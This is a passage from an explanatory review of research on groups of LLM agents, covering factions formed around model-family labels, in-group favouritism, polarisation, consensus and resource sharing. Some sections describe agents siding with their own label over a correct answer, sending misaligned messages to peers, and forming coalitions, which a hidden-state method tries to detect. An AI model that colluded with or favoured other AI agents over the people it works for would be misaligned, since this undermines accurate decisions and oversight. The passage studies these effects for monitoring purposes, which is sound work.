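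Without labels, the communities were almost unrelated to model family. All 24 configurations with true or shuffled family labels met the test for a faction, and none of the 12 unlabelled ones did. The split was about as strong when the families were equal in size, so it did not depend on one family having the most votes.

The agents also talked about the labels. About 60% of messages in Leader Election with true labels named a model family, while none did in the unlabelled games that the researchers checked. One Qwen model that the researchers had labelled as GPT wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence" and moved its vote to a GPT candidate.

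Its switch is typical of the mislabelled runs, in which blocs formed around the false labels. The real families met the test for a faction in only two of the 12 mislabelled configurations, both with nine agents divided 4, 3 and 2. With those sizes, giving every agent a false label means all the members of one real family share a label, so some overlap between real families and false labels was unavoidable.

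The agents could not reliably tell when their family labels were false. When asked which family they belonged to, unlabelled models answered correctly only 35% of the time. Models with a false label repeated it 78% of the time and gave their true family 11% of the time.

Family names could still matter because of their reputations, if models were trained on text that calls Qwen reliable or GPT popular. But reputation can't be the whole explanation, because factions formed in every colour configuration. With nine agents in Exclusion, AMI reached 0.95, close to a perfect split by colour. So whether the same models formed blocs depended on a word in the prompt.

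### Why a label might matter so much

The agents may have formed factions partly because they had little else to go on. In Exclusion, an agent has to name someone for removal and knows only numbers, past votes and labels. "Remove a GPT agent" is an obvious proposal in that position, and an agent is unlikely to propose removing its own kind. In one game, an agent suggested cutting the GPT agents from three to two while keeping "all other factions at 3". The lack of other information would explain why the blocs were clearest in Exclusion, but it can't be the full explanation, because agents also formed blocs on a task, described below, where they had real arguments to discuss.

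Labels also affect how readily a model conforms to a majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that, even with arbitrary labels such as "Blue" and "Green", models followed a majority from their own group somewhat more and a majority from the other group less, and the second effect was larger. The models did not discount a consensus among humans in this way. If the coding agents behave similarly, the main danger from a label is that agents 4 to 9 will give too little weight to a correct warning from agents 1 to 3.

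### What the split cost

Labelled groups needed about 30% more rounds on average and produced about 55% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

The results behind these averages varied widely. Nine agents electing a leader succeeded in every unlabelled run and 96% of labelled ones. For twelve agents playing Exclusion, the success rate fell from 82.5% without labels to 50% with them. The overall success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where even without labels only 8 of 100 runs succeeded, and no labelled run did.

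The voting rule probably increased the delay the factions caused. A leader needs seven of nine votes and each family has three, so even two united families cannot elect anyone. The coding agents need only five votes, so a bloc of three could win with two outsiders. Factions might delay that group less, but a bloc could also get its way more easily.

Labels caused both the blocs and the delays, which leaves open whether the blocs caused the delays. The runs with shuffled family labels suggest that they did. With nine agents in Leader Election, shuffled labels produced weaker blocs than true labels and increased the number of rounds by 20% rather than 42%. The pattern was similar with 12 agents. With 25, true and shuffled labels produced blocs of about equal strength and delays of about equal length.

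Neither game has a right answer, so a faction could not help by spotting a mistake. To test a case where it could, the researchers repeated Leader Election with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The elected leader's answer became the group's answer. Blocs formed again (AMI was 0.28 to 0.40 with true labels). Groups of nine succeeded on 82% of questions without labels and 75% with them. Groups of 12 succeeded on 72% without labels and 64% with them.

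One transcript shows how a bloc can spread an error. A Qwen agent had the right answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent whose answer was C, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". The Qwen label also led it to consult only copies of its own model. It wrote to two of them, both replied with C, and it changed its answer to C. The group later elected the agent it had backed, with seven of nine votes, and got the question wrong.

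A group could also fail on these questions by electing nobody, and the success rates don't distinguish between the two kinds of failure. The labels clearly made groups worse at reaching decisions. They probably also made groups worse at correcting errors, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

The experiments have limits. The researchers designed both games, the agents could only exchange text, and the factions lasted for one game of at most 30 rounds. The models were all open-weight, and none was among the strongest available. However, blocs still formed when the researchers removed Gemma, so the result does not depend on that one unusual model family.

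### Closed models and the cost of taking sides

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tests 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main experiment, eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. Each agent then makes separate choices under different conditions, some with the labels or the history hidden. Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives to its own group minus the points it gives to the other.

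The first result casts doubt on much of the earlier research. In every published minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find, the agent gave away points that it could not keep. Under those rules, the 12 OpenAI models that responded strongly to a group label alone favoured their own group by a median of about six points. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about two.

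Del Giudice and colleagues' games resemble the version that requires no sacrifice, because an agent gives up nothing by backing its own label. Labels may matter less than these games suggest when agents have something to lose. But someone voting on the design of an online shop usually gives up nothing either, so that version may be the right comparison for many groups at work.

Chen also found that agents learn to take sides by watching. When giving had a cost, ten rounds of shared history increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect extended to strangers who had the agent's own group label but had never played. To find out what the agents were learning, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. Agents that read about a group whose members always split evenly showed almost no favouritism. In all 15 models, agents that read about their own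 group favouring the other side also favoured the other side. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed loyalty to their own side.

Chen also wrote histories in which one member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Capable agents may therefore be able to judge a colleague by its record, even after blocs have formed.

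Three of the newest models hardly took sides. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much the same way. But when Chen gave them an invented history in which each group favoured itself, Astra gave its own side 5.6 more points than the other, Sonnet gave 5.7 more, and Opus only 0.8 more. Chen's explanation is that Astra had kept splitting the points evenly because it started that way and so never saw anything else.

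In a mixed group, six of the nine coding agents might run on Astra and the other three on a model that favours its own label. The six might stay fair, or they might pick up the habit from the three. Chen's invented histories don't show how many partisans it takes to spread the habit, because everyone in them favoured their own side.

Once blocs exist, removing the group labels may not be enough to end favouritism. Chen's agents continued to favour members of their own group after the labels disappeared, because they remembered who had belonged to it. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, this favouritism fell to about zero once the candidates also had new names. Chen also let agents in unequally rich groups switch groups for free, and on eight models none did.

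The size of these effects depends on the wording of the prompt. Rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect of history on some small and medium-sized models, but the nine stronger models showed the effect under every wording.

Evidence from a more realistic task is mixed. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether agents running competing businesses sent fewer or more misaligned emails to agents from the same model provider. The main analysis found no clear difference. The odds of a misaligned message were 1.12 times as high between agents with the same provider, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 1.68. When a GPT model judged the messages instead, the odds were 1.71 times as high, so the researchers consider the question unresolved. A shared provider also differs from a visible label, which is what mattered in Del Giudice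 and colleagues' games.

### Whom agents choose to contact

Agents that can choose their contacts may separate before they vote on anything. For *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) collected more than a million such choices from four older models. Each simulated network began with four members and grew to 350. Each newcomer had one trait, such as "liberal" or "conservative". It saw the traits and number of connections of 50 existing members, then picked three to connect with.

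When newcomers saw only how many connections each member had, they chose the most popular members. When they also saw a trait, they tended to choose members who shared it. On the scale used to measure this, 1 means all connections are between similar members, 0 means the trait makes no difference, and negative values mean opposites connect. The networks divided most by political orientation and least by gender and education. GPT-4o Mini scored close to 1 on almost every trait, while Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average.

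Hilbert's *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks* compares the result with a well-known 2009 graph of political polarisation among people. The resemblance is fairly simple to explain, since the prompt told the model to act as a new member of a social network and gave it a demographic trait. A model that knows how people choose their friends could produce these networks without having the same preferences when it works as a coding agent. The division is also only in who contacts whom, which doesn't show whether opinions then drift apart.

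Small details of such prompts can change the outcome. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a simulated person the same but changed how the prompt presented that person. This altered whom the agents interacted with in a simulated echo chamber. In a two-player game, it changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points. In a broader audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that herd effects and other group behaviour from earlier studies often vanished or reversed under stricter controls. A common fault was that the prompts revealed what the experimenters were looking for.

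Del Giudice and colleagues' study is less open to this objection, because its prompts never mention factions and its unlabelled runs act as a control. But printing a family name beside every agent may lead the agents to treat the name as important because it was included, which could account for some of the effect.

One type of agent can also gain a large share of the influence over a group without its members siding with one another. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied networks of 100 agents. One agent would write a message to persuade another to connect, and the recipient would decide how strong the connection should be. Types of agent that were already prominent attracted still more connections. This was partly built in, because the software that proposed connections took prominence into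 account. More surprisingly, weaker models sometimes became the most central, depending on the roles in their prompts, and false statements then spread further.

### Detecting coalitions from internal states

The agreement graph can detect an alliance only if the agents act on it where an observer can see. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) instead looks for coalitions in the agents' hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output.

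For each pair of agents, the method estimates their mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's hidden states reduces uncertainty about the other's. These estimates become the weights of the links in a graph. The method then splits the graph in two, choosing the split with the lowest score. To score a split, it divides the total weight of the broken links by the total link weight of the agents on one side, does the same for the other side, and adds the two results. Without the division, the lowest-scoring split would often just separate one poorly connected agent. Repeating the procedure on each half can reveal smaller coalitions inside larger ones.

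The researchers first tested the method on 12 small networks that learned by trial and error. The networks were divided into three groups of four, each made up of two pairs, and earned rewards for choosing the same action as their partners. The method found every pair in all five runs and separated the groups cleanly in four. When the researchers swapped two agents between groups during training, rewards dipped but soon recovered. After that, the agents' hidden states showed the new membership even though their performance no longer showed that anything had changed.

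A control experiment tested whether the method would detect coalitions that did not exist. The researchers trained 12 agents separately, so that members of a group gave the same answer 98% of the time without influencing one another. Methods based only on behaviour reported three coalitions. The new method correctly found none when each agent received different inputs during the measurement. When all the agents received the same inputs, it reported the false coalitions too.

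That last detail also weakens the positive result. In the first test, only members of the same group received the same target as part of their input, so the method may have detected the shared input rather than coordination between the agents. This problem would arise constantly with nine coding agents that read the same files.

The second test used a single language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which read short descriptions of four people, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The researchers treated the hidden states at the four names as if they were four agents. When the text described two teams, the method recovered them in all five sets of prompts, even when the text implied the teams only by describing who worked with whom. When the text put Alice and Bob on one team but described Alice as working closely with Carol, the hidden states matched the team label.

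This fits with the effect of labels in Del Giudice and colleagues' games, but the test used four names inside one model, not an alliance between separate language models. The method also requires access to hidden states, which customers of closed models normally don't have. Berg and colleagues suggest using it to flag groups for closer inspection, since it cannot show that agents are colluding or what they intend.

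## When do populations of agents polarise, and when do they agree?

Groups of AI agents usually move towards agreement when a designer decides which agents each one hears from. They have split into lasting camps when they could choose their own contacts, and have stayed divided when they were prompted to favour what they already believed. Both kinds of split can occur without the labels that produced factions in the voting games, because agents can also divide over the question they are discussing.

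### Ten thousand communities

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated more than 10,000 communities of agents to find out when they converge. Most had 32 agents, all running on the same small model (GPT-4o-mini or a version of Gemma, Qwen or Llama). The agents voted on a question with two possible answers, sent each other short messages giving a reason, and voted again, for eight rounds.

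Some communities answered competition maths problems, and each agent in them had gained some expertise by seeing the worked solution to a different problem. Other communities responded to political statements, for example that stricter gun laws would reduce violent crime, and each agent played a person based on a real survey respondent. Each agent heard from only a few others. The researchers made some ties friendly and others unfriendly by sorting the messages an agent received into those from sources it tends to agree with and those from sources it tends to disagree with.

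Each agent voted five times per round, and its opinion was the average of those votes, between −1 and 1. A community's net opinion is the average of its agents' opinions, and its conviction is the average of their squares. If 16 agents have an opinion of 1 and 16 have an opinion of −1, the net opinion is 0 and the conviction is 1, which is polarisation. If 16 are at 0.2 and 16 at −0.2, the net opinion is also 0 but the conviction is only 0.04, which is indifference. If all 32 are at 1, the net opinion and conviction are both 1, which is consensus.

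Communities mostly began indifferent. Conviction then rose for every model and both kinds of question, and the share of communities in consensus grew from round to round. But the results don't show how often agents polarise, because the researchers set the cut-offs separately for each model and topic so that indifference, polarisation and consensus each got about a third of the observations. On political statements, a fully committed Llama community that splits 31 to 1 counts as polarised, while a GPT-4o-mini community that splits 23 to 9 counts as being in consensus.

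Discussion improved answers on maths but moved three of the four models to the right on politics. On maths, a wrong majority became correct more often than a correct majority became wrong with all four models. On politics, the share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama stayed near 53%.

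The gain on maths may be smaller for agents that can think before they vote. The researchers asked for answers without any working, and kept only the questions on which the agents' answers varied most. The messages may have supplied some of the reasoning missing from the votes.

### The simplest equation for agreement

El and colleagues explain these results with mathematics that physicists developed for magnets, in which atoms tend to point the same way as their neighbours. In the simplest version, every agent holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1, and sees the group's average opinion, m. The group settles when

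m = tanh(Jm/T)

Here J is how strongly the other agents influence each agent, and T is the randomness in each agent's choice. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The right-hand side gives the agents' next average opinion if the current average is m, so the average stops changing when the two sides are equal.

Suppose randomness is low, at T = 0.5J, and the group starts with a slight lean of 0.1. The average rises to tanh(0.2), or about 0.2, then to 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles near 0.96, with 98% of the agents on one side. A group that starts at −0.1 ends near −0.96, so the early lean determines which side the group settles on, whether or not that side is right.

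If randomness is high, at T = 2J, the same lean of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05, then to 0.025, and disappears, so the group stays undecided however long it talks. The switch from growing to shrinking happens at T = J, which physicists call the critical temperature. El and colleagues estimated that their communities were below this temperature with every model and on both topics, which would explain why they rarely stayed indifferent.

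The equation assumes that any agent will move if the pull is strong enough, so it leaves out agents that never yield, a few of which can sometimes shift the rest of the group. It also cannot produce polarisation, because it applies the same pull to every agent. Two camps can last only if something pulls different agents in different directions.

### How repulsion makes two camps

El and colleagues' own version gives each pair of agents its own tie. It measures the total social pressure in a community, which physicists would call its energy:

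E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ

Agent i's opinion, sᵢ, is either +1 or −1. Jᵢⱼ is 1 if agents i and j have a friendly tie, −1 if their tie is unfriendly, and 0 if they never communicate. The double sum counts every pair twice, so the formula halves it. The last term contains gᵢ, the agent's own leaning on the question. Pressure is low when friends agree, opponents disagree and agents hold opinions that match their own leanings.

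In a group of four agents, suppose agents 1 and 2 are friendly with each other, as are agents 3 and 4, but the four ties between the pairs are unfriendly. Ignoring the agents' leanings, if all four agree, the two friendly ties lower the energy by 2 and the four unfriendly ties raise it by 4, so E = 2. If the pairs take opposite sides, all six ties lower the energy, so E = −6. The agents will therefore tend to split. If all six ties are friendly, the two energies swap, and the agents will tend to agree.

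The same thing happens in the simple equation if a large group has two equal camps and the pull between them is reversed, so that each camp moves away from the other's opinion. At T = 0.5J, one camp settles near 0.96 and the other near −0.96. Nearly every agent has taken a side, but the average is 0, as it would be in an undecided group.

To predict an agent's next vote, the researchers turn the pressure into a probability:

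P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + gᵢ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and β is the strength of social influence relative to randomness. This version assumes that friendly and unfriendly ties have equally strong effects in opposite directions. It predicted some models' votes little better than chance, so the researchers estimated the two strengths separately.

Friendly ties had weights between 0.99 and 3.03, depending on the model and topic. Unfriendly ties never had a weight above 0.73, but the weight was positive in six of the eight cases, so an agent usually moved slightly towards a source it supposedly disagreed with. Only GPT-4o-mini on politics clearly moved away, with a weight of −0.47. Repulsion this weak can't keep two camps apart, although strongly opposed personal leanings still could.

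With separate strengths, the formula scored 75% to 86% at predicting votes, with equal weight given to agents that switched and agents that didn't. Always predicting no change would score 50%. The formula did about as well on a mixed group of 64 agents running on two much newer models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But communities with the same agents, ties and question often ended differently when the researchers reran them, so the formula is better at predicting the mix of outcomes across runs than the outcome for a single group.

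*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) also found little repulsion. On all five models, agents with strong opinions either moved towards a hostile neighbour's opinion or kept their own. When two communities started far apart, the gap shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. It hardly shrank when the prompts gave the agents a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

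### One camp or two

In El and colleagues' communities, opinions changed while ties stayed the same. Structural balance theory, which began with the psychologist Fritz Heider in 1946, describes how ties may also change.

Suppose agent 1 is friendly with agents 2 and 3, who are hostile to each other. Agent 1 can reconcile them, which leaves one camp of three, or side with agent 2 against agent 3, which leaves a camp of two and an outsider. Both outcomes are balanced, because the friend of a friend is a friend and the enemy of a friend is an enemy. If a friendly tie counts as 1 and a hostile tie as −1, the ties among any three agents are balanced when their product is positive.

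If every set of three is balanced and every pair has a tie, the whole group forms either one camp or two. Any agent's friends must be friends with one another, its enemies must also be friends with one another, and each friend must be hostile to each enemy. Three mutual enemies break Heider's rules, since any two of them have a reason to join forces against the third. A looser 1967 version of the theory allows this case, and so allows more than two camps.

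"Balanced" here means only that no agent is under pressure to change its ties. Two hostile camps of equal size are balanced, but they may be unable to reach decisions and may end up in a damaging conflict.

An early test on language models is a weak guide to how current agents behave, because its results depended heavily on the model and on one word in the prompt. Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, let three agents revise their ties for ten rounds from each of 64 starting patterns. In one set of runs, groups on Llama 3 70B always reached balance when the prompt called the ties "appraisals", but only 19% of the time when it called them "opinions". Balanced groups on the two Llama models mostly ended as one friendly camp, while those on Mistral most often ended as three mutual enemies.

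### Following the majority

The simple equation has also described agents with nothing to argue about well. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw all the others' current choices and chose again. The prompts contained no instruction to agree, and the agents had no reward for agreeing and no memory of earlier rounds.

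Most models followed the majority anyway, and nine of the ten fitted the tanh curve well. The researchers call the ratio J/T the "majority force". If it is below 1, the group stays undecided. Complete agreement requires a ratio above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.1 for nine agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Between these two thresholds, a majority forms but some agents always stray from it.

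For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, so agreement became practically impossible above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. The limit for GPT-4 Turbo was around 1,000 agents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are old, so the limits for current ones may be higher.

In one demonstration, researchers repeatedly split a population of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B until it consisted of small groups that each agreed. Whenever a group had not agreed after about ten turns per agent, the researchers divided it according to the agents' current choices, so the agents did not form factions on their own. The large group had failed to agree because its members' choices were too random, and nothing in the set-up gave them a reason to oppose one another.

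The experiment tested whether the agents could reach a decision, not whether the decision was good, since they could have agreed on anything. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports De Marzo's own modest reading, in which agents have "a basic ingredient" of cooperation but the experiment is no proof that they could manage a complicated joint project. De Marzo also warns that conformity alone can lock a population of well-behaved agents into a bad position.

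### How group size changes what agents choose

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies which option a group agrees on. It uses a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, and drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

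Nearly all groups agreed on a word, but not always the one a single agent would have preferred. Some groups strengthened a preference their members already had, and others developed one although their members had none. When the choice was between "her" and "his", the four models tested had nearly identical individual tendencies, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

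A group could also reverse its members' preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". So an operator who tests one coding agent, or a trial group of three, may not learn what nine will choose. Real coding agents would have arguments to exchange, which might matter more than such small preferences. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short justifications, new biases still appeared and grew with group size, but more testing is needed to tell whether reversals also still occur.

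Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one pair of words on Llama and around 10,000 for one pair on Qwen. In these games, the consistency reflected only the size of the group, so an operator who ran a large group ten times and got the same answer each time might mistake this for evidence that the answer was right.

Agents can also agree because they started with the same bias. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), identical agents sat on a grid and answered yes or no after seeing the answers of their four neighbours. Their agreement came mostly from a preference built into the model and much less from their neighbours. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a debating group will settle on a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold that depends on the models' initial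 bias and on how random their answers are.

### Agents that choose their own contacts

The clearest case of polarisation comes from a simulation in which agents could choose their contacts. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran networks of 1,000 agents, mostly on GPT-3.5. The agents in each network discussed one issue: support for the Democrats or Republicans, gun control, or a ban on abortion. Their only assigned background was a starting opinion on a five-point scale from left to right.

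In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, decided whether to talk to a current contact or someone new, and tried to persuade the agent it chose. It then updated its own opinion based on the messages it received. At the start, neutral agents were the largest group, at 40%. By the end, the neutral share had fallen to 22.5% on the parties, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and most of the other agents had joined a left-leaning or right-leaning camp.

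The agents increasingly talked to their own side, and this made them more extreme, as Sunstein's work on like-minded groups would predict. Contact with opponents did not reliably moderate their views, and sometimes seemed to make them more extreme. The left-leaning camp was larger at first, partly because agents on the right sometimes wrote messages that contradicted their own position. When the agents had to check their messages for consistency, the camps became about equal in size, but the population still polarised.

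When Piao and colleagues then replaced the self-chosen contacts with random ones or a fixed network, one camp came to dominate instead. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between studies, because the agents and the topics stayed the same.

Changing agents' contacts had much less effect once the population had polarised. Letting agents hear only from moderate opponents changed opinions by about 2%. Telling agents to be open-minded reduced polarisation by 11.8%, and neutral messages from prominent agents reduced it by 8.8%. A designer who wants to prevent camps should probably plan the network before the agents start talking.

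Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, observed far more agents but had no control over them. They analysed a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all AI agents, covering 32,000 agents and 7 million posts. Each agent had a memory and could post, reply and follow others, and most began with a written backstory.

Agents were 1.9 times as likely to follow similar agents as they would be by chance. Connected agents became more alike over time, while their posts drifted away from their backstories. The agents formed two clusters in their views of humans, one mostly hostile and one mostly friendly.

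Whether the agents were more politically polarised than people depends on the measure. The researchers compared 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative agents with human social networks from earlier studies. The agents' politics were strongly opposed, with a polarisation score of 0.78, against 0.33 to 0.42 for people. But politics had less effect on whom the agents followed. On a scale from 0 (politics makes no difference) to 1 (everyone follows only their own side), the agents scored 0.13 and people 0.58.

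The study is descriptive, so it can't show that talking caused the division. The researchers also left out agents without a clear political leaning, which makes the rest look more divided than the whole population. Some of the division may have come from the backstories. The backstories alone predicted an agent's political side with a score of 64 out of 100, and adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score only to 69.

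### Why the results differ

| Study | What the agents discussed | Who heard whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and colleagues | Maths or politics | A few fixed contacts | Growing consensus, some polarisation |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Two meaningless options | Everyone saw everyone | Agreement, up to a size limit |
| Flint and colleagues | Which of two words to use | Random pairs | Agreement in nearly all groups |
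| Piao and colleagues | Politics | Agents chose | Two camps |
| Hashemi and Macy | Anything | Agents chose | Opposed views, weak separation |

Researchers had models for most of these outcomes before language models existed, and *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes the main ones. In these models, people who keep averaging their neighbours' opinions reach consensus. If they stay attached to their first opinion, some disagreement remains, and if they listen only to people with similar opinions, they form several clusters. If they also move away from opinions unlike their own, they can split into two extreme camps. The experiments with agents may differ mainly in which of these conditions their designers created.

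Whether agents polarise or agree probably depends most on who talks to whom. Every study in the table that found strong agreement had fixed the agents' contacts or drawn them at random, and Piao and colleagues could turn two camps into one by doing the same. The number of contacts matters too. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Claude agents kept a wide spread of opinions (6.9) when each heard only its nearest neighbours in a ring, but the spread fell to 0.2 when every agent heard all the others. The nine coding agents will probably converge if they share one channel, but they may not if each can choose whom to message.

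Personas can keep a disagreement going because agents return to them after each conversation. A coding agent instructed to cut costs will still have that instruction after hearing a good argument for spending more. But agents can also polarise without personas, as Piao and colleagues' agents did.

The topic matters because agents on both sides of a maths problem can converge on the right answer. El and colleagues found that friendly neighbours had more influence when their answer was correct than when it was wrong. A political statement gives the two sides no such answer to converge on, and when the options are meaningless, agents have no reason to resist the majority. The maths and politics results aren't directly comparable, though, because the maths agents had worked solutions while the political agents had personalities.

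Differences between models only partly explain why some populations polarise and others agree. Piao and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, the one model that did not fit De Marzo and colleagues' curve. It even leaned slightly against small majorities, which would make a group of GPT-3.5 agents unusually likely to stay divided. But Piao and colleagues report similar polarisation with GPT-4o and Llama 3, both of which followed the majority in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that agents running the same model can agree in one set-up and polarise in another.

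## Do rival groups share scarce resources better than identical agents?

Rival groups of agents can prevent a shared resource from overloading if one group holds back whenever the other makes requests. This works only if the resource can serve a whole group at once. Agents that choose independently at random do nearly as well without factions. In one study, adding tribes to a small population of language models reduced overload when the resource was scarce but slightly increased it when the resource was plentiful.

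### When every agent has the same idea

When 18 of 30 agents choose the same branch name, the group can easily recover. Making the same choice did far more damage in Anthropic's job queue, where agents all followed the same strategy and swamped the queue with millions of requests. In another experiment, agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which ruined their scores.

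Communication doesn't reliably produce variety. Anthropic let a group of agents communicate and asked each one to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. But 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum learned to specialise when they searched software for security flaws. Anthropic suggests a central forum as one possible way to increase variety, and expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and makers.

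Models also struggle to differ from each other when they are trying to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 301 people and 16 models from 2025 or earlier to name things such as a city or a colour. When the goal was to give a different answer from an unseen partner, two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of a model. The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure. Pairing different models reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) similarly found that knowing the other player is a copy helps two agents to match but does not determine which one should do something else.

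### How opposed crowds cancel out

Suppose 100 agents share a resource, and in each round every agent either requests one unit or waits. If they all make the same choice, and are equally likely to make either, the resource receives 100 requests or none. If they belong to two crowds of 50 that always do the opposite of each other, it receives 50 every time. If each agent independently tosses a coin to decide, it receives 50 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5.

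| How the 100 agents choose | Capacity 60 | Capacity 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd | Overload in half the rounds, by 40 | Overload in half the rounds, by 60 |
| Two opposed crowds of 50 | No overload | Overload in every round, by 10 |
| Independently | Overload in about 2% of rounds | Overload in about 97% of rounds, by about 10 |

With capacity 60, the rivals clearly do better than the single crowd. With capacity 40, the result depends on what an overload does. If the resource turns away surplus requests, the rivals receive 40 units in every round, while the single crowd averages 20 because it leaves the resource unused half the time. If any overload shuts the resource down, neither the rivals nor the single crowd ever receive anything.

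The independent agents are nearly as steady as the rivals, and they can adapt to a smaller capacity. If each has a 30% chance of making a request instead of 50%, they overload a capacity of 40 in about 1% of rounds. Two equal crowds that take turns can't reduce their demand below 50.

Hart and Johnson (2002), in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, give the general rule. They study the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. If n agents follow one strategy and m agents follow its exact opposite, the two crowds contribute

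(n − m)² / 4

to the variance of demand, which is the square of its standard deviation. Two crowds of 50 contribute nothing. Crowds of 60 and 40 contribute 100, so the standard deviation is 10, twice that of independent agents. To be steadier than coin tosses, the crowds have to be more even than 55 to 45.

Each agent in this theory is a simple program that uses whichever of its strategies has scored best so far. Crowds therefore constantly gain and lose members, so they are not factions. Agents with short memories have few strategies to choose from and tend to crowd onto the same ones. With longer memories, the crowds shrink and the opposing crowds grow, which makes demand steadier. If memories are very long, hardly any two agents share a strategy, and they behave like independent coin-tossers again.

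### Adding tribes one step at a time

The physicist Neil Johnson later tried a similar game with language models in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). He used seven agents running on six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. These models are tiny and old, but Johnson wanted ones that could run in a car or on a medical monitor without a reliable internet connection.

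Each agent's model read a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicted the next number. From this prediction, the software calculated f, the model's probability that demand would fit within the capacity. The agent then made a request with probability

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

An agent's disposition, p, determines how it uses its model's forecast. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If the forecast gives an 80% chance that there will be room, the follower has an 80% chance of making a request and the opposer has a 20% chance. An agent with p = 0.5 ignores the forecast and makes a request half the time. When demand fitted within capacity, agents that had made requests gained a point and those that had waited lost one. When demand exceeded capacity, the scoring reversed.

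Johnson compared five populations, which differed in whether the agents ran on different models, whether they could learn by adjusting their dispositions, and whether they formed tribes.

| Population | Different models | Learning | Tribes | Overload when the resource was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | No | No | No | Lowest |
| Identical learners | No | Yes | No | Highest |
| Mixed models | Yes | No | No | In between |
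| Mixed learners | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| Mixed learners with tribes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High, but lower than without tribes |

The capacity ranged from 1 to 6. Johnson calculated the results for the first two populations mathematically and ran each of the others 20 times at every capacity, for 500 rounds per run.

Johnson added a rule for forming tribes, so they did not arise spontaneously. All seven agents started in one tribe. Each agent became more or less loyal depending on how well it and its tribe did, and if its loyalty fell too low, it defected to the tribe whose disposition was most like its own. Within about 50 rounds, the agents had typically split into three followers, three opposers and one agent on its own.

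In the run that Johnson describes, one OPT agent joined the two Pythia agents instead of the other OPT agent. Johnson takes this as a sign that disposition matters more than model family. But the rule sorted agents by disposition, and the agents couldn't see family labels, so the result doesn't conflict with the blocs that Del Giudice and colleagues found.

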